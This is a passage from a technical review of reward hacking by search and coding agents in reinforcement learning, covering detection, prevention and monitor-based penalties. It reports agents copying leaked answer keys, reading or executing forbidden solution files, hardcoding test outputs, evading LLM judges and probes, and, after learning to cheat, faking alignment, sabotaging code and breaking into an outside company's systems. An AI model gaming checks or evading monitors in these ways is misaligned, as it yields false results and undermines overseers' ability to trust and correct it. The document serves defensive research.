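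Huang and colleagues use a string comparison to check whether the answer matches the declared source, which limits the opportunity for gaming. When they replaced it with a language model, average accuracy rose only from 0.4160 to 0.4187. String comparison suits short answers, but it doesn't distinguish a passage that supports the answer from one that merely contains the same words.

Neither a gradual schedule nor a stricter match would teach the agent to judge whether a page is true. If an agent reads the false article about the fictional law and answers $8.7 million, it has used its search results faithfully and can cite a page that supports the answer. The outcome reward would mark that answer wrong in training, but only if the training corpus contains such articles. EchoSpec deliberately adds them, which requires trainers to know in advance which passage holds the real evidence.

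## How can cheating be detected?

Reward can rise because an agent is getting better at research or at finding shortcuts. To find out which, trainers can change something that only one of the two depends on, such as the corpus or the grader, and see whether the score changes. They can also read rollouts, or plant a shortcut and see whether the agent takes it. Much of the most careful work on detection has used coding agents, so its results may not carry over to search agents.

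### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

In the invented example of the debt table, the average training reward reaches 0.35 when 14 per cent of rollouts use the table, and 0.60 when half of them do. Suppose the trainers also test the agent on a copy of the corpus without the table. If the agent goes back to the filings when it can't find the table, its test score stays at 0.25. If it gives up, its test score is about 0.21 at the earlier point and 0.13 at the later one. Either way, the training reward rises above the test score well before most rollouts use the table.

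A test can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. New questions about the same companies, asked on the original corpus, would not expose the shortcut because the table answers those too. The shortcut could also go undetected if the test grader had the same weaknesses as the training grader.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built this kind of comparison into 30 programming tasks for coding agents. Each agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that it can run as it works. Hidden tests then check whether the same features work together. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while one hidden test might require all three in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

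$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the trend was loose (R² of 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

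The gap did not close when the agents searched longer for a better program. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which version to revise next, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on. More revisions give an agent more chances to build a sound program, but also to find one that passes only the visible tests.

The "reward hacking gap", Δ, shows how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but some of it is probably honest failure. One agent did cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. In other cases, the agent built features that worked separately but not together, as a struggling programmer might. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill played a part. Someone still has to read the code to find out what caused a gap.

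### Switching search off

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal leakage, where a model memorised an answer in training, from external leakage, where it retrieves the answer during the test. Closed-book accuracy can reveal only internal leakage.

Chen and colleagues compared training environments for DR Tulu 2 and found that simulated training raised accuracy with live search from 27.5 to 38.2 per cent. An agent that had memorised answers could still give them with search turned off. If accuracy without search on the same questions hardly rose during that training, memorisation could explain little of the improvement.

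A flat closed-book score wouldn't rule out leaks in the corpus. DR Tulu 2's training questions come from documents in its own corpus, which also contains pages from the live web. If one of those pages listed the answers, the policy could learn to find it in every rollout without memorising anything. Its closed-book accuracy would stay as low as that of an agent that doesn't cheat, because it couldn't reach the page with search turned off.

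A closed-book test on a public benchmark can't show whether the model has memorised its training questions, so trainers need to run the test on both sets of questions. If the starting model already knows most of the answers, trainers can learn little from the test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, one research agent scored 89 per cent with search off and 91 per cent with it on.

### Scanning the corpus for answers

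Scanning the corpus for pages that contain a question together with its answer is more useful than scanning for the answer string alone. The answer-only scan is the simplest, but on its own it is nearly useless because the corpus has to contain the answers. For example, "1951" appears on many legitimate pages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, combined three checks. They matched web addresses against patterns such as dataset names and exam-preparation sites. They also measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. Finally, a language model judged whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer. Compared with human labels on one question set, this judge detected 83.3 per cent of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms. On another set, 94.85 per cent of the leaks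 it reported were real.

They applied the checks to Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, as it answered medical questions on the live web. The last column follows from their counts of questions:

| Question set | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Questions where the agent retrieved a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
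| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

In one rollout, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and immediately adopted that answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 per cent. That figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 per cent overall but 20.8 per cent on questions for which no suspicious address turned up. But the agent retrieved a leaked answer on only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. The same subtraction on MedQA gives a negative number, which would mean that contamination lowered the score. The two groups of questions probably differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate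 the effect of leaks.

Pang and colleagues made a better comparison by blocking the leaks and measuring accuracy on the same questions again. They flagged a rollout only if a pattern match found a suspicious query or address and a language model confirmed that the retrieved content closely matched the question. They flagged 11.2 per cent of rollouts by an agent called Agents-A1. Blocking the leaks reduced accuracy on those questions from 91.6 to 46.5 per cent, and overall accuracy from 63.4 to 58.3 per cent. The agent could therefore answer nearly half of the leaked questions without the leaks, and counting every flagged rollout as an undeserved success would have roughly doubled the leaks' estimated effect on overall accuracy.

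Both studies examined pages that agents retrieved from the live web during tests. Trainers who run a simulated web can scan the entire corpus before training, including leaks that no agent has found yet. But a scan for copied questions would miss the debt table, which lists companies and years but repeats no question. To catch it, trainers could look for single pages that pair many of the questions' subjects with their reference answers. This search would find both a regulator's table and a stolen answer list, so a person would have to tell them apart.

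### Deleting the supporting documents

Trainers who know which documents support an answer can remove them and ask the question again. This is most informative alongside a closed-book test:

| Search off | Supporting documents deleted | Full corpus | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model knew the answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Another page gives the answer |
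| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The agent needed the supporting documents |

The middle row is the only case that a closed-book test can't detect. The other page may be a leak or sound evidence that the question writer didn't know about, so the trainers have to look at what the agent read. They also need several attempts per question, because an agent can guess right once. Guessing is common after exact-match training. In the EchoSpec experiments, this training made agents almost completely stop abstaining when the evidence was missing.

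An agent can get the result in the bottom row without doing the intended research. If a question repeats distinctive phrases from its source document, the agent may find that document by pasting the question into a single search. Deleting the document removes both the evidence and the shortcut, so this agent gets the same result as one that worked through every hop.

The opposite test catches some of these cases by keeping one document and removing the rest. *Dr. Free* (2026) uses it to score newly written questions by how much the full evidence adds to the support for an answer. On a question about Lake Ontario, this gain fell from +1.422 to −0.953 once the comparison included the passage from which the question was written, because that passage alone was enough. On another question, the gain fell from +9.754 to −0.117 once the comparison included each piece of evidence separately. *Dr.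 Free* also prints questions from the earlier Dr. Zero system that were labelled as needing two to four hops, although the model wrote them without searching and the starting passage stated each answer directly.

### Reading the rollouts

A right answer after very few steps may indicate a shortcut. Pang and colleagues use this to check their training questions. An agent with web access attempts each question, and if it succeeds in fewer than a set number of tool calls, they suspect that the question allows a shortcut. Another model then reads the agent's steps and rewrites the clues that let it finish so quickly.

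The number of steps in a rollout is an unreliable sign of cheating, because a good query can find honest evidence at once and a cheating agent may keep working after it has the answer. The terminal agent that found the reference file for the news ticker still processed the video. In the OpenSeeker rollouts that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent kept searching long after the answer had first appeared. Trainers would therefore do better to sort successful rollouts by when the answer first appears than by their total length.

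Reading at random avoids depending on any theory of what cheating looks like, but it easily misses rare behaviour. If 2 per cent of rollouts cheat and someone reads 100 of them at random, the chance of seeing no cheating at all is

$$(1 - 0.02)^{100} = 0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

The chance depends heavily on how common the cheating is:

| Rollouts that cheat | Chance that 100 random readings include none |
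|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

If 2 per cent of rollouts involve cheating, a reader needs to sample 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. Finding no cheating in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, a training run of 64,000 rollouts would include almost 2,000 cheating attempts, most of them probably rewarded.

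These figures hold only if the reader recognises every case and cheating is spread evenly. If the reader notices only 60 per cent of cases, the chance that an audit of 100 finds nothing rises from 13 to 30 per cent. If cheating instead happens on every attempt at 2 per cent of the questions and nowhere else, someone who reads all eight rollouts for each of 12 questions, 96 in total, has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no cheating. Reading one rollout from each of 100 questions is better.

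A filter can make the reading much more efficient. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 rollouts cheat, and that a filter for early answers flags 1,000 rollouts, including 120 that cheat. Cheating then makes up 12 per cent of the flagged group, and a reader who checks 25 of these at random has a 4 per cent chance of finding no cheating. The other 80 cases are among the 9,000 unflagged rollouts. If the reader also checks 75 of those at random, the chance of missing every cheating one is 51 per cent. The unflagged cases may involve a different trick, so reading only the flagged rollouts would be unwise.

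### Planting a shortcut on purpose

With all of these tests, someone must decide afterwards whether the agent cheated. Planting an exploit makes this easier, because the researchers know where the shortcut is and can record when the agent uses it. Amit Roth, Yonathan Efroni and three others introduced this approach for text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026).

In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested coding agents for cheating in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder called "admin" to each of 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a test of programming and command-line work. The folder held the reference solution and the grader's tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. A monitoring program recorded every time the agent read or changed one of these files.

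They ran five models once on every task under each of five conditions. Apart from the condition with no warning, each prompt included an instruction that was more specific than the last. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Avoid any hacking vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read the admin folder |
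|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, a vague warning roughly halved the rate of cheating, and a hint about leaks cut it to below 6 per cent. Gemini cheated more with either warning than with none. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because designers who knew about a leak could remove it. Even under an exact prohibition, GLM-5.2 executed the forbidden files in one run, then reasoned that the instruction only prohibited reading them.

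The monitor records access reliably, but access is not always cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note's printed text explains only what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor counts this the same as Gemini copying the reference solution. It also covers only the planted files, so an agent that exploits some other weakness counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on all reward hacking.

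The results are also a poor guide to other kinds of cheating. The four models other than Gemini cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests means violating the specification, but on at most 2 per cent in another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of those four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

With the vaguest warning, agents cheated more on tasks that took longer to solve, and half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. An auditor who reads only the end of a rollout could miss the moment when the agent found the answer.

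### A planted answer key for search agents

A similar test for search agents could work as follows, though this is a proposal and not an established method:

1. For each test question, the researchers write a page that is clearly labelled as an evaluation answer key. It contains the question and a plausible wrong answer.
2. They add the page to the corpus for one rollout and remove it afterwards.
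3. The retriever shows only the page's title and address, so the agent has to open the page to see the answer.
4. The researchers record whether the page appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer matched it.

Separating these events matters because a search agent doesn't control what the retriever returns. Seeing the title doesn't show that the agent cheated, and it might open the page out of curiosity. Giving the planted wrong answer would be strong evidence of copying, because honest research should rarely lead to it. An agent that opened the key and then rejected it after finding better evidence would count as having looked but not copied.

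The nearest existing test is Shah and Ozgur's, in which they also add a false article for one rollout and then remove it. But the article is presented as evidence, so an agent that believes it may be doing honest but careless research. An agent that relies on an answer key is taking a shortcut, because the key has no value as evidence.

Researchers should run the test on saved versions of the policy without updating them. If they ran it during training, a key with right answers would teach the agent to cheat and one with wrong answers would teach it to distrust keys, and either would change the behaviour they want to measure. The test would show how readily an agent takes an obvious shortcut, but not whether the ordinary training corpus contains leaks or whether the agent would recognise a less obvious leak, such as the debt table.

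### Predicting when cheating will take over

Trainers also want to know how soon a shortcut will become common. In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tried to predict this for models learning to solve LeetCode programming problems. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

SimHack tracks the probabilities that a rollout on each training problem will be correct, cheat or do something else, without simulating the language model. At every step it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using patterns learned from real training runs. Successful cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of times when cheating might set in.

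Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for eight training recipes on a four-billion-parameter model, using only samples of that model's behaviour before training. For comparison, they also made predictions from five real runs of each recipe:

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
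| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the early end of the range (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack was much better at predicting the typical onset and at ranking recipes by risk, but only slightly better at the early end, which matters most to a trainer who wants to stop a run before cheating takes hold.

In these experiments, some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach a cheating share of one half, although the simple replicator model of the debt table had suggested that the starting share would be decisive, along with the two success rates. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all affected the onset. More rollouts per problem brought it forward, perhaps because they gave the policy more chances to find the loophole. An audit that finds no cheating in the starting model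 is therefore weak evidence that a long training run will stay free of it.

The method works only for cheating that trainers can already detect, because it learns from runs in which a detector has labelled each rollout. The experiments used two known loopholes, and the reference runs came from the same environment as the runs to be predicted. To apply the method to a search agent, trainers would need a reliable way to label the agent's shortcuts and enough money for several reference runs with long rollouts.

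## How can cheating be kept out of training?

Cheating spreads in training only if it earns more reward than solving the task honestly, so the best time to stop it is before the first rollout. A team can remove questions and pages that allow shortcuts, then test the environment for any that remain. Once training has started, the team has to rely on a detector that will sometimes be wrong.

### Dropping questions that don't need research

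The usual first step is to drop questions that the policy can answer from memory. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, removed every question that the policy got right in any of eight attempts with its tools switched off, which was about a quarter of them. A second filter kept only questions that the policy got right at least once but fewer than four times, leaving about 2,200 for training.

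A question that passes the memory test may still need only one search. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) submits each whole question to a web search engine and to BM25, a standard keyword retriever, and keeps the question only if neither search solves it. Each step must also be findable with a narrower query that doesn't contain the answer, which guards against impossible questions. *SearchArt* (2026) instead has trained annotators exclude any question that one or two superficial searches would settle.

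Questions with bad reference answers also need to be filtered out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping questions if a model judged the reference answer invalid or if they depend on websites the agent's search tool can't reach. It also treats a question as suspect if a weak model does better on it than a strong one, since the reference answer may be wrong but plausible.

### What over-filtering costs

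The any-of-eight rule removes many questions that the model doesn't know. If a model has a probability g of guessing the answer, and its guesses are independent, the rule removes the question with probability 1 − (1 − g)⁸:

| Number of equally plausible answers | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that the rule removes the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
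| 100 | 1% | 8% |

Real models tend to repeat the same guess, so the true figures are probably less extreme. Even so, the rule would remove most questions about which of two films came out first, although answering them without guessing takes at least two facts. Removing them has some benefit, because an outcome reward on such a question rewards a random guess half the time. A trainer who wants to keep these questions could also ask for both release dates.

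*RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents remember long documents, has a milder rule. Three models attempt each question without the documents and are told to abstain if unsure. *RECON* removes a question only if at least two of them answer it correctly, which removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8 per cent). The questions are too different from those in *Rufus-Air* to compare the two rates, but a lucky guess is much less likely to remove a question under this rule.

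Strict filtering removes questions about well-known subjects first, so the agent trains mostly on obscure ones and gets little practice at recognising when it doesn't need to search. It also shrinks the training set, so the policy sees each question more often and has more chances to memorise the answer. Filtering once at the start would miss this memorisation, so trainers should repeat the closed-book test during training.

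Rewriting a question is an alternative to dropping it. Deng and colleagues replace exact details with vaguer ones, so that "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". They also combine facts from different sources. If one page lists an artist's performance at a venue and another page lists a second artist's performance there, the clue might be that both artists performed at the same venue, which probably no single page states.

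More candidates fit a vaguer clue, and a question with enough vague clues has more than one correct answer. Deng and colleagues audited draft questions that a strong agent had failed to solve, and found that only 72 per cent had a unique answer and 74 per cent were unambiguous. Rewriting the questions raised these figures to 90 and 88 per cent. Training on the original drafts would have punished some agents for finding a correct answer other than the expected one.

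### Keeping the answer out of the corpus and the examples

The next step is to remove pages that leak the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two blocklists. One blocks address patterns for datasets, papers and blogs known to reprint questions with their answers. The other blocks any page that approximately matches both the question and the answer. Like any scan for copied questions, these lists would miss the debt table.

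Another approach is to ask about things that don't exist, as SearchGym does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the FictionalHot test set this way in *ReSeek*. They took a tenth of the questions from six public datasets and had GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones, so that Taylor Swift became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style page for each invented subject, with a new fact as the answer, such as an album release in 2007. The researchers added these pages to the 2018 Wikipedia corpus.

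Without search, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 0.1 per cent of the 5,116 questions correctly, compared with 40.8 per cent on TriviaQA. With search, Search-R1 scored only 3.4 per cent and Li and colleagues' own agent 6.1 per cent, even though the corpus contained the invented pages. Li and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the test isolates reasoning from memory. But SearchGym's agent, which had trained in its invented world, answered 75 per cent of that world's simple questions. Perhaps the retriever rarely finds a few thousand invented pages among millions of real ones, or some of the rewritten questions are unclear.

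FictionalHot would make poor training material as it stands, because at a success rate of 3.4 per cent, about three quarters of groups of eight rollouts would contain no right answer, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Invented facts prevent an agent from answering from memory, but trainers still have to make sure that the agent can find them.

The examples that an agent imitates before reinforcement learning need similar protection. *GrepSeek* builds them backwards from the answer, so the model that writes them could search for that answer directly. To prevent this, an answer-leak rule forbids the command for each step from containing that step's answer or any other name for it. For the perfume question, a command to find the singer's birthplace could include "Britney Spears" but not "McComb".

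A second model, which doesn't know the answer, then drafts the reasoning for each step from what an agent would have seen so far. The first model edits the draft to fit the verified command. A final check discards any example that mentions a name or fact too early. A small drawback of this rule is that the examples never show an agent guessing an answer and searching for it to check, as good researchers often do. The agent can still learn to do this during reinforcement learning, because the rule doesn't apply there.

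### Checking that honest work can succeed

If a task can't be completed honestly, every reward for it comes from a shortcut, a lucky guess or a grader's mistake. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how common such tasks are on simulated websites, where agents perform tasks such as placing orders and updating profiles. They had language models generate 500 websites and found that fewer than half of the tasks were feasible. Some pages had broken links or contradicted each other, and some tasks needed a button that wasn't there.

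The system checks links and data with ordinary code and uses language models to look for subtler faults. It fixes the most serious fault first, then repeats the checks and repairs until every task has a working route and no critical fault remains.

| | No checks | Code checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per website | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Feasible tasks | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
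| Tasks that people completed | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |

The full system took 18 minutes per website. Most of the training benefit came from checking feasibility. Without that check, the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7 to 38.5 per cent.

For a search agent, the equivalent is SearchGym's test that the retriever can find the evidence for every link. Such a check shows only that the task can be solved without cheating, and the agent may still find a shorter route by cheating.

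### Sending an agent to look for shortcuts

Trainers can use another agent to find shortcuts before the policy does. Deng and colleagues run a strong search agent on every draft question. If it finds the answer in too few searches, they remove the clue that gave the answer away, replace evidence that one page covers, or make a detail vaguer, then test the question again. This fixed 70 per cent of the shortcut-prone drafts. On average, the number of searches rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the answer first appeared in round 12.1 instead of 5.4.

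They also removed the precautions one after another, and the agent's accuracy on the questions rose from 64.2 to 92.0 per cent while its searches fell from 92.3 to 30.7. A model that learned by imitation from the fully protected questions scored 61.9 on BrowseComp, against 54.9 for one that learned from a less protected version. Easier questions may be less useful for training for several reasons, so this doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the difference.

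*SGR-Bench* (2026), a test for search agents, relies on trained reviewers instead. In the last of three rounds, they look for existing web pages that give the answer and for other ways to skip the intended research. Reviewers may spot a shortcut that no agent would try, but they are too slow to screen tens of thousands of training questions.

The most thorough account of automated screening is about coding. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes two large models whose reinforcement learning consisted mainly of programming tasks. In many of these tasks, the agent had to fix a bug that the software's developers had already fixed in a later version. In one rollout, an agent assigned to repair pytest, a tool for testing programs, installed a newer release and read the solution there.

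Xiaomi combined four measures:

1. **Corrective examples.** Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on cases of its own cheating. In each, it recognised the error in its reasoning, revised that step and carried on with the task as specified.
2. **Environment preparation.** Xiaomi deleted build logs, grader output and leftover copies of the solution. It kept each project's history only up to the point where the task began, and blocked network access to later versions.
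3. **Adversarial screening.** A "hack agent" started from known exploits and looked for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could no longer find an exploit that worked.
4. **Audits.** Xiaomi reviewed rollouts throughout training and used what it found to improve the environments. A grader also inspected the code and set the reward to zero if it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer.

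Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts throughout training. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so a rate of 2 per cent would still mean around 500 cheating rollouts per update. The figure also excludes any cheating that the grader missed. Xiaomi says the corrective examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figures for their effect, and it didn't test the four measures separately.

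*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) describes training one agent for several kinds of task. In an early run with less preparation, the agent used leaked code in 12.33 per cent of all rollouts on CodeWorld, a set of tasks that involve adding features to software. It used leaked code in 42.84 per cent of the rollouts that earned a reward. If every cheating rollout was rewarded, about 29 per cent of all rollouts earned a reward, and only about 16 per cent earned one without cheating.

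The tasks were also very hard. In the initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts at 83 per cent of them, so an agent had little chance of earning reward without using the leaks. The researchers removed project history that exposed the fixes, along with build files, installed copies of the software and duplicate source folders. They also protected the test files and restored them before grading, so that an agent couldn't change its own test. They don't report how often the agent cheated afterwards.

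A search environment has similar leftovers. The trainers' question files, the question-writing agent's notes, and cached results from earlier runs should stay outside the corpus. Trainers could check for leaks by giving a hack agent the question and telling it to find the expected answer without researching it. Even if the hack agent found none, the policy might find one during training.

### What to do with a flagged rollout

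When a detector flags a rollout as cheating, trainers can set its reward to zero, drop it from the update or give it a negative reward. Suppose that one of eight rollouts answers honestly and correctly, three earn the reward by cheating and four answer wrongly. The detector catches two of the three cheats. With GRPO, the advantages would be:

| Response | Honest success | Caught cheat | Missed cheat | Wrong answer |
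|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Set the reward to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Drop the rollout | +1.41 | – | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Set the reward to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

Dropping the caught cheats stops training from reinforcing them but doesn't discourage them. The other two responses do discourage them, the negative reward more strongly. Under all three, however, the missed cheat gets the same advantage as the honest success, so if the detector keeps missing one kind of cheating, training favours that kind. This is the basis of the worry that penalties teach concealment. Training can have this effect even if the policy has no intention of hiding anything.

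In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November study, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these responses. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. The two detectors were an LLM judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They counted a run as cheating if exploits outnumbered correct solutions or if the model's answers had largely broken down.

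Every run without a detector ended in cheating, and so did most runs with a simple penalty from either detector. The researchers had set both detectors to falsely flag about 5 per cent of honest answers.

To see how good a detector has to be, consider the rewards. A solution earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged solution lost 3. Let p be the share of problems that the policy solves honestly, d the share of cheats that the detector catches and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are

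$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 3d \qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 3p - 3f$$

so honest work pays better only if

$$d - f > 1 - p$$

With p at 0.35, d at 0.9 and f at 0.1, cheating earns 0.8 and honest work 1.25, the same figures that Wong and colleagues give for a detector with 90 per cent accuracy. The harder the problems, the better the detector must be. For the starting success rates on their three sets of problems, the requirements are:

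| Problems | Solved honestly at the start | Catch rate must exceed false-alarm rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 80 points |
| Medium | 38% | 62 points |
| Easy | 49% | 51 points |

Without a detector, 60 per cent of runs on easy problems ended in cheating, compared with 100 per cent on hard ones. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy problems. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delayed it.

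A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated detectors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy and random mistakes did as well as the real ones or better. A real detector's mistakes follow patterns that a policy can learn to exploit. Four LLM judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones worked better during it. The policy trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B.

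Adding a second judge may not help much. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34 per cent. Trainers who want an independent check probably need one that works differently, such as planted exploits.

Small penalties, and detectors set to flag very little, did nothing to stop the cheating. Stronger penalties and more sensitive detectors suppressed it better, but the strongest setup produced a model that gave only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. In that setup, the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution. Dropping rollouts flagged by the probe stopped the policy from learning to change its internal activity to escape detection, though some runs still cheated. Dropping rollouts flagged by the judge brought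 no benefit.

Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive detector even though it raises more false alarms. How much harm those false alarms do depends on how common cheating is. If 2 per cent of 10,000 rollouts cheat, a detector that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest rollouts will flag 180 cheats and 980 honest rollouts, so a penalty would fall mostly on honest work. Xiaomi requires a grader to confirm each case, which avoids much of this problem but takes more computing time.

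They then combined a more sensitive detector with easier training data, using a stronger judge or dropping the rollouts that the probe flagged. They tested the combination on two other tasks, a medical chat and biography writing. In the chat, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this by 23.2 percentage points without lowering performance, and the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points with a small loss in performance. In the biographies, the model could raise its score by adding false details. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The judge's success on biographies is encouraging because that task most resembles writing a research agent's long answers. All the experiments used one small model that didn't reason before answering.

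A penalty can also leave the underlying fault in place. Nagori's penalty for bad formatting increased copying because the reward still favoured it. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics can counter a trick only while some rollouts avoid it. *Maco-RL* describes a series of failed repairs on office tasks, where a lenient LLM judge gave high scores to rollouts full of invalid tool calls. One rollout received full marks although the system had rejected 90 of its tool calls in 144 turns.

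The researchers first subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error, then shortened the rollouts, but the behaviour came back each time. They then ended a rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. They kept the earlier fixes in place, so the last one may not have worked alone. For a search agent, the equivalent would be to end a rollout as soon as the agent opens a known answer key. This rule makes sense only if the key is unmistakable, because a false alarm would discard a rollout with no cheating.

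### Limiting the harm if the policy learns to cheat

Some cheating will probably get through, and it may change how the policy behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming environments that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded.

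One explanation is that the model learns about itself as well as the task. If its instructions imply that cheating is wrong but training rewards cheating anyway, the update may strengthen a general tendency to ignore what people want. As a more concrete worry, Wong and colleagues mention that agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity test. Unchecked reward hacking is one suggested explanation for the break-in.

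Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving in other ways. During training, the trainers state in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The policy may still cheat, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so. The trainers leave this permission out when they deploy the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the method ties the unwanted behaviour to a prompt that doesn't occur in normal use. The Anthropic study found that it removed the wider misbehaviour even when the model had learned to cheat.

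*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) supports this. Misbehaviour rose clearly in runs that learned to cheat and didn't rise in runs that never did. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The researchers also tried to get the same effect without a prompt, by first training the model on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, but the view didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. A model's stated view of cheating may therefore matter less than whether its prompt permits cheating at the time.

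Inoculation conflicts with safeguards that tell the agent not to cheat. Xiaomi told its agent not to look up existing solutions, and Roth and colleagues found that specific warnings sharply reduced cheating by most models. An inoculation prompt instead permits cheating, and may well increase it during training. It would suit a team that expects its environment to leak and can't fix it, but a team that has closed most of the leaks might do better with a clear prohibition.

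The protection may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. For an inoculated search agent, an obvious trigger would be a user's prompt that resembles the training prompt, such as one saying that any method of finding the answer is fine. Testers should include prompts like this as well as ordinary questions.

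It isn't clear how much of this applies to search agents. A programming agent that replaces its own tests is plainly breaking the rules, and so is a search agent that opens a file labelled as an answer key. But an agent that copies a date from the debt table may have no reason to think it is doing anything wrong. If wider misbehaviour comes from knowingly breaking rules, this kind of shortcut should do less harm to the model's general conduct, though the agent still wouldn't learn to read the filings.

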